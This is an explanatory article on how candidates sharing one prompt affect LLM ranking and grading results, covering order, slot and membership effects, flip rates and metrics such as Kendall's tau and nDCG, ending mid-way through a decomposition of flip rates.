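# How candidates in a shared prompt influence one another when language models rank or grade them

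## What does it mean for items in one prompt to influence one another?

Developers use large language models to rank search results, recommend products, moderate comments and mark students' work. Many put a whole list of items into one prompt, and the model's verdict on an item can then depend on the other items and on its position among them. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the example of a school science question about how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance. A student answered, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." The reference answer is almost identical, and the human grade was CORRECT.

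Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, also graded the answer CORRECT when it was alone in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar then placed it in three random batches of 25 answers. The model graded it PARTIAL in batch A, where it came fourteenth, PARTIAL in batch B, where it came fifteenth, and CORRECT in batch C, where it came eighth. The grade varied even though the prompt included the sentence "Each answer is graded on its own." The model assigned a probability of at least 0.85 to each of these grades. In batch A, the grade stayed PARTIAL when the researchers relabeled the answers or reworded the instruction.

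### Formats for judging many items

Much of the research comes from web search, where a fast retriever collects candidate documents for a query and a language model then reorders them, a step called reranking. *Deal With It* (2026) gives 100 and 1,000 as common numbers of documents. The model can judge the documents in several formats, which differ in how many documents share a prompt and in what the model returns.

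| Format | Items in one prompt | What the model returns | Calls for 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item grading (pointwise scoring) | One | A score, grade or yes/no | 100 |
| Pairwise comparison | Two | The better item | 9,900 for every pair in both orders; about 240 with heap sort |
| Setwise ranking | A small set, such as three | The best item, or all the relevant ones | About 125 to 130 with heap sort |
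| Listwise ranking | A list, such as 20 | The whole list in order | 9 with overlapping windows |
| Batch grading | Several, such as 25 | A separate verdict on each | 4 |

The pairwise and setwise counts come from Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*. They used heap sort, which skips most of the possible comparisons, and stopped it once it had found the ten best documents. The counts depend a good deal on the set-up. Their own listwise runs, for example, took 245 calls because their models accepted so little text that only four documents fitted into a prompt.

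In single-item grading for search, the model typically answers whether a document is relevant, and the probability of "yes" becomes the score used to rank it. In listwise ranking, the model receives numbered passages and writes an ordering such as "4 > 5 > 2 > 3 > 1", without scores. In batch grading, the items share a prompt, as in listwise ranking, but each gets its own verdict, as in single-item grading. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) calls this batched pointwise scoring.

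The usual reason to grade items in batches is to save money, since a shared prompt includes the instructions once instead of repeating them for each item. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) proposed the method in *Batch Prompting* and found that costs fall almost in inverse proportion to the number of items per prompt, by up to five times with six items. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) consider a social scientist with 100,000 texts to code on four variables. Coding one text on one variable per prompt takes 400,000 calls, but coding 25 texts on all four variables per prompt takes only 4,000. They estimate that this reduces the bill for a mid-tier model from about $337 to under $50. Social scientists still usually put one text in each prompt. Elsewhere, batching is standard advice. For example, Anthropic's developer guide *Content moderation* recommends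 putting several messages into one prompt when moderation need not happen in real time, and warns that larger batches might slightly lower quality.

"Batch" can also mean a set of separate requests submitted together. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that accepts many requests at once but handles each one independently. Items sent one per request therefore never share a prompt and cannot influence one another.

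People also put items together because they want a comparison. Sorting items by scores from separate prompts works only if a 0.8 in one prompt means the same as a 0.8 in another. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) argues that calibrating scores across prompts is very difficult, and unnecessary because a ranking needs only the relative order. A model shown two documents can pick the better one without a common scale. Zhang, Hofstätter and colleagues make a similar case for longer lists in *Rank-without-GPT*, where the model can compare the passages before ordering them.

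### Lists too long for one prompt

A hundred passages did not fit into ChatGPT's prompt at the time, so *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) proposed a sliding window that starts at the bottom of the list. With eight passages, a window of four and a step of two, the model first orders the passages in places 5 to 8, then those now in places 3 to 6, then those in places 1 to 4. The two best passages from each window carry over to the next, so a good passage can move from the bottom to the top in a single pass. For 100 passages, the usual setting is a window of 20 and a step of 10, which takes nine calls that must run one after another.

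This procedure determines which passages appear together in a prompt. A passage that starts among the last twenty and always finishes in the upper half of its window appears in all nine prompts, while a passage that the retriever placed in the top ten appears only in the last one. Half of the passages in every window after the first are there because of how the model ranked them earlier, so one odd ranking near the bottom can change which passages share the later prompts. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* that one pass can guarantee only the top ten, much as one pass of bubble sort guarantees only the top item.

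Newer models can take all 100 candidates at once. Liu and colleagues found that the models of 2024 generally ranked worse this way than with windows, unless they had been trained for the task. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model sees the whole pool but names only the best and worst passages. The program removes those two and calls the model again on the rest, so 50 calls order 100 passages. In each call, every passage still in the pool is a neighbour of every other.

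### Why the model does not keep the items apart

Most of the models in these studies are decoder-only. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it, including the model's own output.

In the batch of 25 student answers, the prompt gives the grading scale, then the answers in order, then the request for a grade on each. When the model processes the twelfth answer, the first eleven are already part of its input. It processes all 25 before it writes the first grade. It then writes the grades in the same order, so when it writes the twelfth, its input also includes its own first eleven grades.

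The same can be put in symbols. Let x stand for all the texts together and y₁, y₂, … for the verdicts in the order in which the model writes them. The probability of a full set of verdicts is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y₂₅ | x, y₁, …, y₂₄).

Every factor contains all of x, whereas a separate prompt would contain the text of only one item. Every factor after the first also contains the earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar call these two routes of influence the text channel and the verdict channel.

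The formula allows items to influence one another but does not require it. A model could in principle learn to use only the twelfth text when it writes the twelfth grade. But the architecture does not enforce this, and neither does the instruction to grade each answer on its own, which is just more text in the prompt. We therefore need to measure how far a given model keeps the items separate.

### Separability, and what can break it

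Xie and Alanwar call a grader *separable* if it gives each item the same verdict in every context in which the item could appear. An item's context has three parts: its *slot* (its position in the prompt), its *membership* (the set of other items in the prompt), and the *order* of those other items. For example, if the prompt lists A, B, C, D, E, then C's slot is third, its membership is the set {A, B, D, E}, and the order is A, B, D, E.

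| New prompt | Slot of C | Order of the neighbours | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D, E | Changed | Same | Same |
| E, B, C, A, D | Same | Changed | Same |
| A, B, C, D, F | Same | Same, with F in E's place | Changed |

Real prompts rarely change so neatly. Shuffling the whole list alters slot and order together, and drawing a new random batch alters all three parts. The student's answer went through changes of the latter kind. Its grades show that Qwen3-4B is not separable, but they cannot show whether the slot, the order or the other students were responsible. (Over thousands of items, order and slot turn out to account for most of the difference and membership for a smaller part.)

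Separability can also fail for grades but hold for decisions. If the neighbours move a review's grade from four stars to five, and the system only checks whether the grade is at least four, the decision stays the same.

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, instead assume that a model's verdict on a document varies with the other documents in the batch. They define a document's *contextual relevance* as the probability that the model judges it relevant, averaged over all the batches in which it might appear. The verdict from any single batch is then one sample from a distribution.

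### Which influence is wanted

Whether an item's neighbours should affect its result depends on the task. A ranking is relative, so an item's place has to depend on the other items. A grade against a reference answer should not depend on the other answers, because what 24 other students wrote is no evidence of whether this student understood the range of tolerance.

Some tasks fall in between. Huang and colleagues give the example of a query about the ecological role of sea otters in kelp forests. One passage explains that sea otters control sea urchins and so keep the kelp healthy. A second says that unchecked urchins can devastate kelp forests and that control by predators is therefore essential, but it never mentions otters. A third is about seals, whales and dolphins. The second passage is relevant, but this is much easier to see next to the first passage than next to the third, and a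 model given only the second and third might reject both. The first passage therefore helps the model judge the second correctly, even though "relevant or not" looks like an absolute question.

The same thing may happen in real data. Pipal and colleagues had models sort tweets into topics and found that several were more accurate with larger batches, possibly because the other tweets help show where one category ends and the next begins. A reasonable test is whether a careful human with the same instructions ought to take the neighbours into account. They should for the urchin passage but not for the student's answer.

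### Displacement and spillover

Not every change of rank is evidence that items influence one another. Suppose a model ranks five products A, B, C, D, E, and the seller of E then rewrites its description. If the new ranking is E, A, B, C, D, the other four have each dropped one rank. This *displacement* follows arithmetically from E's rise, and the model's assessment of A to D may not have changed. If the new ranking is E, B, A, C, D, E's new description has also changed how A and B compare with each other, an effect called *spillover*.

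Spillover can change scores without changing ranks. Suppose A to D scored 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 before the rewrite, and each scores 0.10 lower after it. Their relative order is unchanged, but a system that keeps everything above 0.55 now drops C. Listwise ranking produces no scores, so spillover is detectable only if the relative order of A to D changes.

Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, does not by itself distinguish the two effects. It is the number of pairs of items in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, so identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. When E jumps from last to first among five items, four of the ten pairs reverse, and tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 even though there is no spillover. Over A to D alone, tau is 1. If A and B also swap, tau is 0 over the whole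 list and (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, over A to D. Measuring spillover with tau therefore requires removing the altered item first.

A pure reordering experiment changes no item, so the whole list can stay in the comparison. Frohmann and colleagues score the same candidates in ten random orders, average tau over all pairs of the resulting rankings, and rescale the average so that 0 means identical rankings, 0.5 means unrelated rankings and 1 means reversed rankings.

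Search studies more often report nDCG@10, which measures quality against human relevance labels on a scale from 0 to 1. Each relevant document in the top ten adds credit to a total, with less credit for lower ranks (in the usual formula, third place counts half as much as first), and the total is divided by the best possible total for that query. nDCG@10 depends only on the order of the top ten. As Frohmann and colleagues note, a threshold applies to the absolute scores, so lowering every score by the same amount can push documents below the cut-off without changing nDCG@10.

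For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of items whose decision differs between two conditions. If the decision is whether an answer is CORRECT, the decision on the student's answer flips between batches A and C but not between A and B. An item that receives "yes" in a share p of its possible batches flips between two randomly chosen batches with probability 2p(1 − p). An item that always passes or always fails therefore never flips, and one that passes half the time flips in half of the comparisons.

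Accuracy is a poor substitute for the flip rate, because decisions that turn wrong can cancel decisions that turn right. In Xie and Alanwar's main experiment, a new random batch changed 11 to 22% of decisions on harmful comments and short answers, while agreement with the human labels changed little. However, part of any flip rate comes from sensitivity to the prompt's wording. Renaming the labels or rewording the instruction, with the batch unchanged, changed up to 4 to 8% of decisions, depending on the model and the task. A flip rate between batches has to exceed that level before it is evidence that the other items in the batch influenced the decisions.

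## How much does the order of the list change the result?

Changing the order of a list can change the result even when the items and the instructions stay the same. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was near either end, an effect they called "lost in the middle". In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. They could make Vicuna-13B win on 66 of 80 questions by choosing which answer came first.

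### Moving one relevant passage

Developers of trained rerankers responded by shuffling the lists in their training data. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether shuffling was enough. For each web search query, they took the top 20 passages from a retriever and moved the relevant passage through positions 1 to 20. All 20 passages fit into one prompt, so the set of candidates stayed the same throughout.

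RankZephyr, a reranker with seven billion parameters, performed worse when the relevant passage came later in the list, even though its training data included shuffled lists. Two other rerankers, First and ListT5, had the same weakness. The researchers' own model, DebiasFirst, was trained with each passage in many different slots and performed about equally well wherever the relevant passage appeared. RankZephyr did slightly better than DebiasFirst when the relevant passage was in one of the first three slots.

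Qiao and colleagues suggest two reasons why models favor early passages. The architecture tends to give early tokens extra attention. The training data also contains more relevant passages near the top, because a retriever has already sorted them, so a model can learn to prefer early positions. Working search engines also often put relevant passages first, which may be why this preference does little harm in normal use. With passages in the retriever's order, RankZephyr averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.511 over ten collections, and shuffling lowered this to 0.498. Shuffling lowered the score of First from 0.516 to 0.498, and that of DebiasFirst only from 0.524 to 0.520.

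The surrounding software can add to the effect of list order. Rerankers sometimes omit passages from their rankings, and a common fix appends the missing ones in their original order.

### Shuffling the whole list

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, shuffled every item instead of moving one. They gave three small open models a single prompt containing a user's history and a list of 15, 25 or 50 candidate films or books, and asked for a ranking. They repeated this with each list in 20 random orders. They read the ranking from the probabilities that the model gave to the item labels, so the same prompt always produced the same ranking, and any difference came from the order.

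They used three measures. *Pairwise preference instability* (PPI) measures how much the preference between two items depends on their positions in the list. The researchers divided the list into regions, such as head, middle and tail. For each combination of regions the two items could occupy, they computed the share of orders in which item i ranked above item j. A pair's instability is the highest share minus the lowest, and PPI is the average over all pairs. If film A ranks above film B in every order with A in the head and B in the tail, but in only 40% of orders with those regions swapped, the pair's instability is at least 0.6.

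*Global preference inconsistency* (GPI) measures how badly the preferences fit any single ranking. The researchers search for the ranking that disagrees least with the results from the 20 orders. GPI is the share of orders that disagree with this ranking, averaged over all pairs. Suppose A ranks above B in 80% of orders, B above C in 80%, and A above C in 90%. The ranking A, B, C disagrees with 20%, 20% and 10% of the orders, so GPI is about 0.17. If C ranks above A in 80% of orders instead, the preferences form a cycle. The best ranking then disagrees with 20%, 20% and 80% of the orders, and GPI rises to 0.4.

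*Listwise output consistency* is the average Kendall's tau over all pairs of the 20 rankings. The results below are for 25 items with no correction for order.

| Model | Data | PPI | GPI | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Films | 0.478 | 0.115 | 0.636 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Books | 0.385 | 0.098 | 0.699 |
| Mistral-7B | Films | 0.473 | 0.120 | 0.629 |
| Mistral-7B | Books | 0.433 | 0.115 | 0.637 |
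| Qwen2.5-7B | Films | 0.541 | 0.137 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Books | 0.450 | 0.122 | 0.619 |

A tau of 0.58 to 0.70 means that the rankings produced from two random list orders put 15 to 21% of the pairs in opposite order. For a list of 25 items, that is 45 to 63 of the 300 pairs.

PPI is harder to interpret because 20 orders give only about two rankings for each of the nine combinations of regions that a pair of items can occupy. A model that chose at random within every pair would score above 0.9. PPI therefore also reflects changes that come from the order of the other items, and a value of 0.48 does not mean that the two items' own regions decide half of all preferences.

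### Why equal exposure is not enough

Researchers often check for order effects by counting how often each slot produces a winner. Bito and colleagues define the *exposure* of a slot as the probability that the item in it finishes in the top five. With 25 items in random order, each slot would have an exposure of 5/25, or 0.2, if position had no effect. Llama-3.2-3B favoured the later slots on the film data, whereas the trained rerankers in Qiao and colleagues' test did best when the relevant passage was near the front.

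Exposure can be flat even when preferences are unstable, because it is an average over items and queries, and opposite errors cancel. For example, a model that compares two items at a time might always prefer the item in the first slot on one query and the item in the second slot on another. Each slot then wins half of the comparisons across both queries, so exposure is even, but every preference reverses when the items change places.

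The same thing happened with one of the three correction methods that Bito and colleagues compared. *Bootstrapping* ranks the list in three random orders and combines the results. *SGS* has the model rank the list, keeps only the top item, shuffles the rest and repeats until no items remain. *STELLA* first measures how a relevant item's position affects the model's choice, then tries several shuffled orders, using that measurement to update its estimate of which item is best. Their results for Llama-3.2-3B on lists of 25 films follow.

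| Method | Queries with a relevant film in the top five | PPI | Average tau | Rankings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.6% | 0.478 | 0.636 | 1 |
| Bootstrapping | 54.8% | 0.299 | 0.748 | 3 |
| SGS | 56.3% | 0.197 | 0.827 | 25, one after another |
| STELLA | 59.2% | 0.833 | 0.118 | Up to 10, after a calibration stage |

STELLA evened out exposure and put a relevant film in the top five most often, but its rankings from different orders had almost nothing in common. One likely reason is that it learns only from the item the model ranks first, which leaves the order of the others poorly determined. In all six combinations of model and data, STELLA had the best hit rate and the worst consistency, while SGS had the best consistency.

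### Equal ranking quality, different decisions

A recommender shows a list, but many systems act on scores. For example, a program may keep every document above a cut-off and pass those to a reviewer. Frohmann and colleagues measured how much reordering changes such decisions. They call their rescaled average of tau over ten random orders τ-PSI:

τ-PSI = (1 − mean τ(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2,

where r₁, …, r₁₀ are the ten rankings and the mean runs over all pairs of them. Without ties, τ-PSI is the average share of candidate pairs that two orders rank differently. On this scale, the uncorrected recommenders above score 0.15 to 0.21.

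Frohmann and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in five ways to score passages and tested each version on 18 search collections, with 100 candidates per query. For each collection, they chose a cut-off score using half of the queries. They then applied the same cut-off to the other half, with the candidates in different orders, and compared the sets of documents that passed. The overlap of two sets is the number of documents in both divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of ten documents share eight, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67.

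| Scorer | nDCG@10 | τ-PSI | Overlap of retained sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.439 |
| Trained on labels from one order | 0.449 | 0.209 | 0.656 |
| Trained on labels averaged over ten orders | 0.455 | 0.130 | 0.743 |
| DebiasFirst, adapted to scores | 0.454 | 0.128 | 0.759 |
| Trained on shuffled copies | 0.455 | 0.129 | 0.760 |
| Trained with a penalty for disagreement between orders | 0.459 | 0.083 | 0.835 |

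The five trained scorers differ by at most 0.010 in nDCG@10, so ranking quality alone gives a developer little reason to prefer one, but their overlaps range from 0.66 to 0.84. Very little of the change between orders is random noise. When Frohmann and colleagues rescored documents in the same order with the steadiest scorer, the overlap was 0.985.

nDCG can miss the difference. For example, one scorer grades the same five documents in two orders, and the system keeps those that score at least 0.50.

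| Document | Human label | Score in first order | Score in second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Relevant | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| B | Relevant | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| C | Relevant | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| D | Relevant | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| E | Not relevant | 0.20 | 0.24 |

C and D swap places, but both are relevant, so nDCG is a perfect 1 in both orders. The system keeps A, B and C the first time and A, B and D the second, so it keeps only two of the four candidates both times. If D holds the one fact that a reviewer needs, whether the reviewer sees it depends on the order of the list. nDCG@10 also covers only the top ten, and a system that keeps many candidates may have its cut-off below that.

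In the real collections, too, the changes were mostly among borderline documents. When documents were judged in two different orders, about 44% of those that passed both times were relevant, compared with 22% of those that passed only once. Losing the documents that passed only once would therefore still mean losing some relevant ones.

τ-PSI is a better guide to the stability of these sets than nDCG@10, though an imperfect one, since it too depends only on ranks.

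Averaging over queries also hides much of the effect of order on individual queries. Across eleven untrained models and the 18 collections, Frohmann and colleagues found a mean nDCG@10 of 0.42. When they took each query's worst result among the ten orders, the mean was 0.29.

The contrast is even sharper for RankZephyr. Shuffling lowered its average nDCG@10 by only 0.013 in Qiao and colleagues' test, but when Frohmann and colleagues gave it 100 candidates in random orders, its τ-PSI was 0.40, not far from the 0.5 of unrelated rankings. Much of that variation probably comes from the lower ranks, since one pass of sliding windows settles only the top ten and can leave other documents near where they started.

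These search results do not isolate order completely. The scorers read the 100 candidates in five prompts of 20, so a shuffle also changes which documents share a prompt. Two of Frohmann and colleagues' other tests avoid this problem:

- **Ten passages in one prompt.** The model scored passages for a question that needed two of them, and a second model answered from the five best. With the untrained scorer, τ-PSI was 0.22 and the answer differed between two orders 22% of the time. The trained scorers reduced this to between 13 and 18%.
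- **Four chatbot responses in one prompt.** The untrained model scored the responses in RewardBench-2, a test set in which one can check the choice against a known answer. For 66% of the questions, its top choice was right in some of the ten orders and wrong in others.

Order alone can change both an answer and a label. The change in labels matters for training because developers use them to teach other models which responses people prefer.

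### Do two orders reveal which lists are unstable?

Ranking every list many times takes a lot of compute. One could reduce this by ranking each list in two orders and running more rankings only where those two disagree. This works only if disagreement between two orders predicts disagreement between other orders.

*When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026) tests how list order affects rankings by Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using lists of 20 items from two recommendation datasets. The models ranked each list in eight fixed orders. Du gave each item in the top ten a weight that falls with its rank, and measured instability as the variance of these weights across orders. Instability measured on the first two orders correlated only weakly with instability measured on four new orders, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.28.

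When the four orders included the original two, the correlation rose to between 0.60 and 0.72. But some of this increase is built in. Let V₂(A) and V₂(B) be the instability within two pairs of orders, and let μ_A and μ_B be the average weights in each pair. The instability over all four orders is then

V₄ = ½V₂(A) + ½V₂(B) + ¼‖μ_A − μ_B‖².

V₄ contains V₂(A), so the first pair of orders predicts V₄ partly because it is included in V₄. A developer who validates a two-order check against a larger set that includes the same two orders will overrate the check.

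Checking four orders instead of two clearly helped in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset, where the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.42. For models of this size, agreement between two orders is weak evidence that a third order would give the same result.

### Sorting when comparisons conflict

In pairwise ranking, each prompt holds only two documents, but the order of the starting list can still change the result because it determines which documents the sorting algorithm compares. Sorting assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Suppose C beats A instead. A bubble sort works up from the bottom of the list and swaps two neighbours when the lower one wins. It makes no swaps if the list starts as A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, so whichever document starts first stays first.

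Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-RankFusion*, had seven models compare every pair among 100 passages in both orders. They recorded a tie when a model changed its choice after the two passages swapped places. Full circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were rare. GPT-4 produced about 79 per query and Llama-3-70B about 10, out of some 162,000 possible triples. Many more triples conflicted because of ties, about 4,450 per query for GPT-4. In one such conflict, A ties with B and B ties with C, but C beats A. In all seven models, at least 98% of the conflicts involved a tie, so sensitivity to the order of two passages accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency in the larger ranking.

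They then reversed the retriever's list, so that its best candidates started at the bottom. With bubble sort, a relevant passage now had to win a long series of comparisons to reach the top, and a single tie or loss could stop it. GPT-4's nDCG@10 fell from 0.720 to 0.677, and that of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, fell from 0.651 to 0.399. Scores fell far less with heap sort, which moves documents along much shorter paths. GPT-4 went from 0.735 to 0.729 and Mixtral from 0.691 to 0.660. These are older models, but the comparison shows that the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice of model.

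The starting order also affects Li and colleagues' method, in which the model repeatedly picks the best and worst passages from the whole pool. Repeated runs from the same starting order gave consistent scores, but changing that order could affect the ranking quality.

### How steady are stronger models?

Frohmann and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 as a scorer. Its nDCG@10 of 0.468 was higher than any of the five trained versions of Qwen3-4B achieved, but its retained sets overlapped by only 0.707. Some of that instability may be noise, because GPT-5.4 does not always give the same grades to the same list. The researchers did not measure how much this alone changes the retained sets.

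The way a program breaks ties can also make the result depend on list order. GPT-5.4 gave whole-number grades from 0 to 3, and nearly half of its candidate pairs tied, so the program had to decide their order. When it broke ties by a fixed document identifier, the best and worst responses it selected for preference training changed between two input orders 49% of the time. When it left tied responses in their input order, as ordinary sorting code does, the selections changed 85% of the time. The grades were the same in both cases, so the extra changes came entirely from the tie-breaking code. A system that uses coarse grades can avoid them by breaking ties with a fixed identifier.

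Most tests of frontier models use only two items. The judge sees a pair, then sees it again in reverse order, and should pick the same item both times. In April 2026, Lech Mazur published a benchmark of this kind using pairs of lightly edited versions of the same story. Among cases with a clear choice in both orders, the median model changed its pick 45% of the time, and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 66%. On average, models chose the first story in 63% of comparisons and rated it 0.26 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7.

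A flip rate in this test can be low partly because the model often makes no clear choice. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, at 20%, but it made a clear choice in only 55% of the cases.

Some flips would happen even if the order stayed the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models identical comparisons 50 times each and found that their preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average. A swap test should therefore include repeated runs in the same order, though the 13.6% figure is not a baseline for GPT-5.4 because the models tested are older.

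The difficulty of the comparison matters more. Mazur's stories are nearly identical by design, and Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Judging the Judges* that flips depend on how far apart the two answers are in quality. Flips were rare on the easy tasks in *Maya a1* (2026), where the open model Gemma 4 31B sorted short texts into three or five categories. When the researchers rotated the list of categories, the model's answer changed on 0.9% of 106 sentiment items, 2.4% of 82 hardware items and none of 58 support tickets. These tests reordered the answer options, not the items to be judged, but they suggest that a clear answer usually stays the same when the list is reordered. The 45% flip rate on near-identical stories is therefore a poor guide to how often order would change judgments of essays that differ widely in quality.

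Besides deciding close calls, order can change the result when a judge is able to tell which candidate is better. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared a machine learning study's original design with a version that contained a planted flaw. They often picked the sound design in one order and the flawed one in the other. To check whether the correct picks were luck, another model read the judges' reasons for them. The more capable judges had identified the flaw in over 86% of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in 92%.

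Even when they correctly chose the design that was sound in both orders, several models were less confident and reasoned for longer when it came second. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5, and much weaker in GPT-5.4, the model that flipped most on Mazur's stories. A model's result on one swap test therefore poorly predicts its result on another. GPT-5.5 is also no longer among the newest models.

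### A small lean can hide many flips

Some studies report only a judge's *lean*, which is how far its share of first-slot choices is from one half. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a lean of 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6. Frontier models generally leaned less than small or cheap ones.

Like exposure, lean can fail to reveal flips. A judge that follows the first slot on half of the pairs and the second slot on the other half has no lean, yet it flips on every pair. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no lean in this study but showed one of the most visible order effects in *Tampered ML*. The results do not contradict each other because the tasks differ, but a lean near zero does not mean that a judge rarely flips.

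Judges also differ in which position they favour. Most of Mazur's judges favoured the first story. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries of news articles, and its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. It consistently favoured the second slot in 794 of them and the first slot in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases, with 68 for the second slot and 38 for the first. A fixed correction in favour of one slot would therefore help with some judges and make others worse.

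A test with two identical answers can miss an order effect. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the judges in such a test correctly declared a tie every time. But when only one answer displayed citations, some of the same judges gave different results depending on which answer came first. A useful swap test therefore needs pairs that differ in the ways that real items do.

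## How much depends on which other items are in the prompt?

When Frohmann and colleagues shuffled search candidates, both the order and the neighbours changed. They note that a candidate's score varies with its neighbours even when the order stays fixed. Measuring the neighbours' effect requires changing the neighbours and the order separately, which Xie and Alanwar designed their main experiment to do.

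### The random-partition experiment

Xie and Alanwar used 2,000 items for each of three tasks. The model gave each item a level on a scale, and a cut-off turned the level into a yes-or-no decision.

| Task | Items | Scale | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Social media comments | 0 (safe) to 4 (dangerous) | Level 2 or higher, which starts at insults or harassment aimed at a person |
| Grading | Students' short answers in science | INCORRECT, PARTIAL, CORRECT | CORRECT |
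| Stars | Yelp reviews, without their ratings | One to five stars | Four stars or more |

Five open-weight models with four to nine billion parameters graded every item alone, then graded the same items in batches of 25. For each task, the researchers randomly divided the 2,000 items into 80 batches three times, and each division is called a *partition*. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause differences in the grades.

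Xie and Alanwar built three more sets of batches from each partition. The table shows what each condition changes for an item compared with its original batch.

| Condition | Order | Slot | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the slot, reorder the others | New | Same | Same |
| Reorder the whole batch | New | New | Same |
| Keep the slot, new neighbours | New | Same | New |
| New random partition | New | New | New |

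Every row has a new order because 24 new neighbours cannot appear in the order of the old ones. In the first condition, five items in each batch kept their slots (first, seventh, thirteenth, nineteenth and last) while the other twenty moved, and only those five counted towards the result. In the third condition, every item kept its slot and all 24 of its neighbours came from other batches.

The researchers also measured three baselines with the batches unchanged. They renamed the keys that identify the items, reworded the instruction, and ran identical prompts one at a time instead of several together on the graphics processor. In the last test, the processor rounds numbers slightly differently, which can change a close decision. This numerical noise changed 0.5 to 2.1% of decisions on harm and grading.

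The next table gives the percentage of decisions that differed between two random partitions, averaged over the three possible pairs. It also gives the largest of the three baselines.

| Model | Harm: new partition | Harm: baseline | Grading: new partition | Grading: baseline | Stars: new partition | Stars: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1 | 4.6 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
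| Qwen3-8B | 14.9 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Granite | 15.5 | 5.9 | 21.9 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| GLM-4 | 17.4 | 6.5 | 16.1 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

For every model, new batches changed at least twice as many decisions on harm and grading as the largest baseline did. These figures compare only two batches per item. Over six batches, 24 to 50% of the items received both a "yes" and a "no".

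Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, were tested on the core of the experiment for harm and grading. A new partition changed 5.9 to 14.6% of their decisions, 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points above the largest baseline. The average was about one decision in ten, compared with one in seven for the smaller models. But larger models did not always change fewer decisions, as Qwen3-32B changed 14.6% on harm, about the same share as Qwen3-8B.

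Larger models seem to improve more at ignoring trivial edits than at ignoring the effects of a batch. In an earlier run on harmful comments, renaming the key of a single item changed 24.2% of decisions for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 3.2% for the 4B model and 1.1% for the 8B model. Moving the comment from its own prompt into a batch changed 24.0%, 12.9% and 12.8%, respectively. A developer who tests only the effect of renaming keys could therefore conclude too early that a model's decisions are stable.

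Smaller batches helped only modestly. With five items per prompt, 9 to 16% of decisions on harm and grading differed from those made on each item alone, compared with 12 to 23% with fifty items.

### Splitting the flips between order, slot and membership

The four conditions can be used to divide the flip rate into parts. Suppose a student's answer is equally likely to appear in either of two batches. Across all arrangements, the model grades it CORRECT 80% of the time in batch A and 40% of the time in batch B. By the formula 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of CORRECT grades, rearranging batch A flips the decision 32% of the time and rearranging batch B flips it 48% of the time, for an average of 40%. If the batch is also redrawn, the answer is graded CORRECT 60% of the time overall, so the flip rate is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%.

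The extra eight points come from membership. This difference between the flip rates for a new partition and for a reordered batch is membership's *main effect*. It would be zero if the answer passed equally often in both batches, however often it flipped within each one. The slot's main effect comes from a similar comparison, using the condition in which the slot stays the same and everything else changes.

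Write F_new for the flip rate in a new partition, F_reorder for the rate when the whole batch is reordered, and F_neighbours for the rate with new neighbours in the same slot. Then

- membership = F_new − F_reorder
- slot = F_new − F_neighbours
- order and interaction = F_reorder + F_neighbours − F_new

The *interaction* is the part of the neighbours' effect that depends on the item's slot. In grading, Qwen3-4B's three flip rates were 13.5%, 12.0% and 12.2%.

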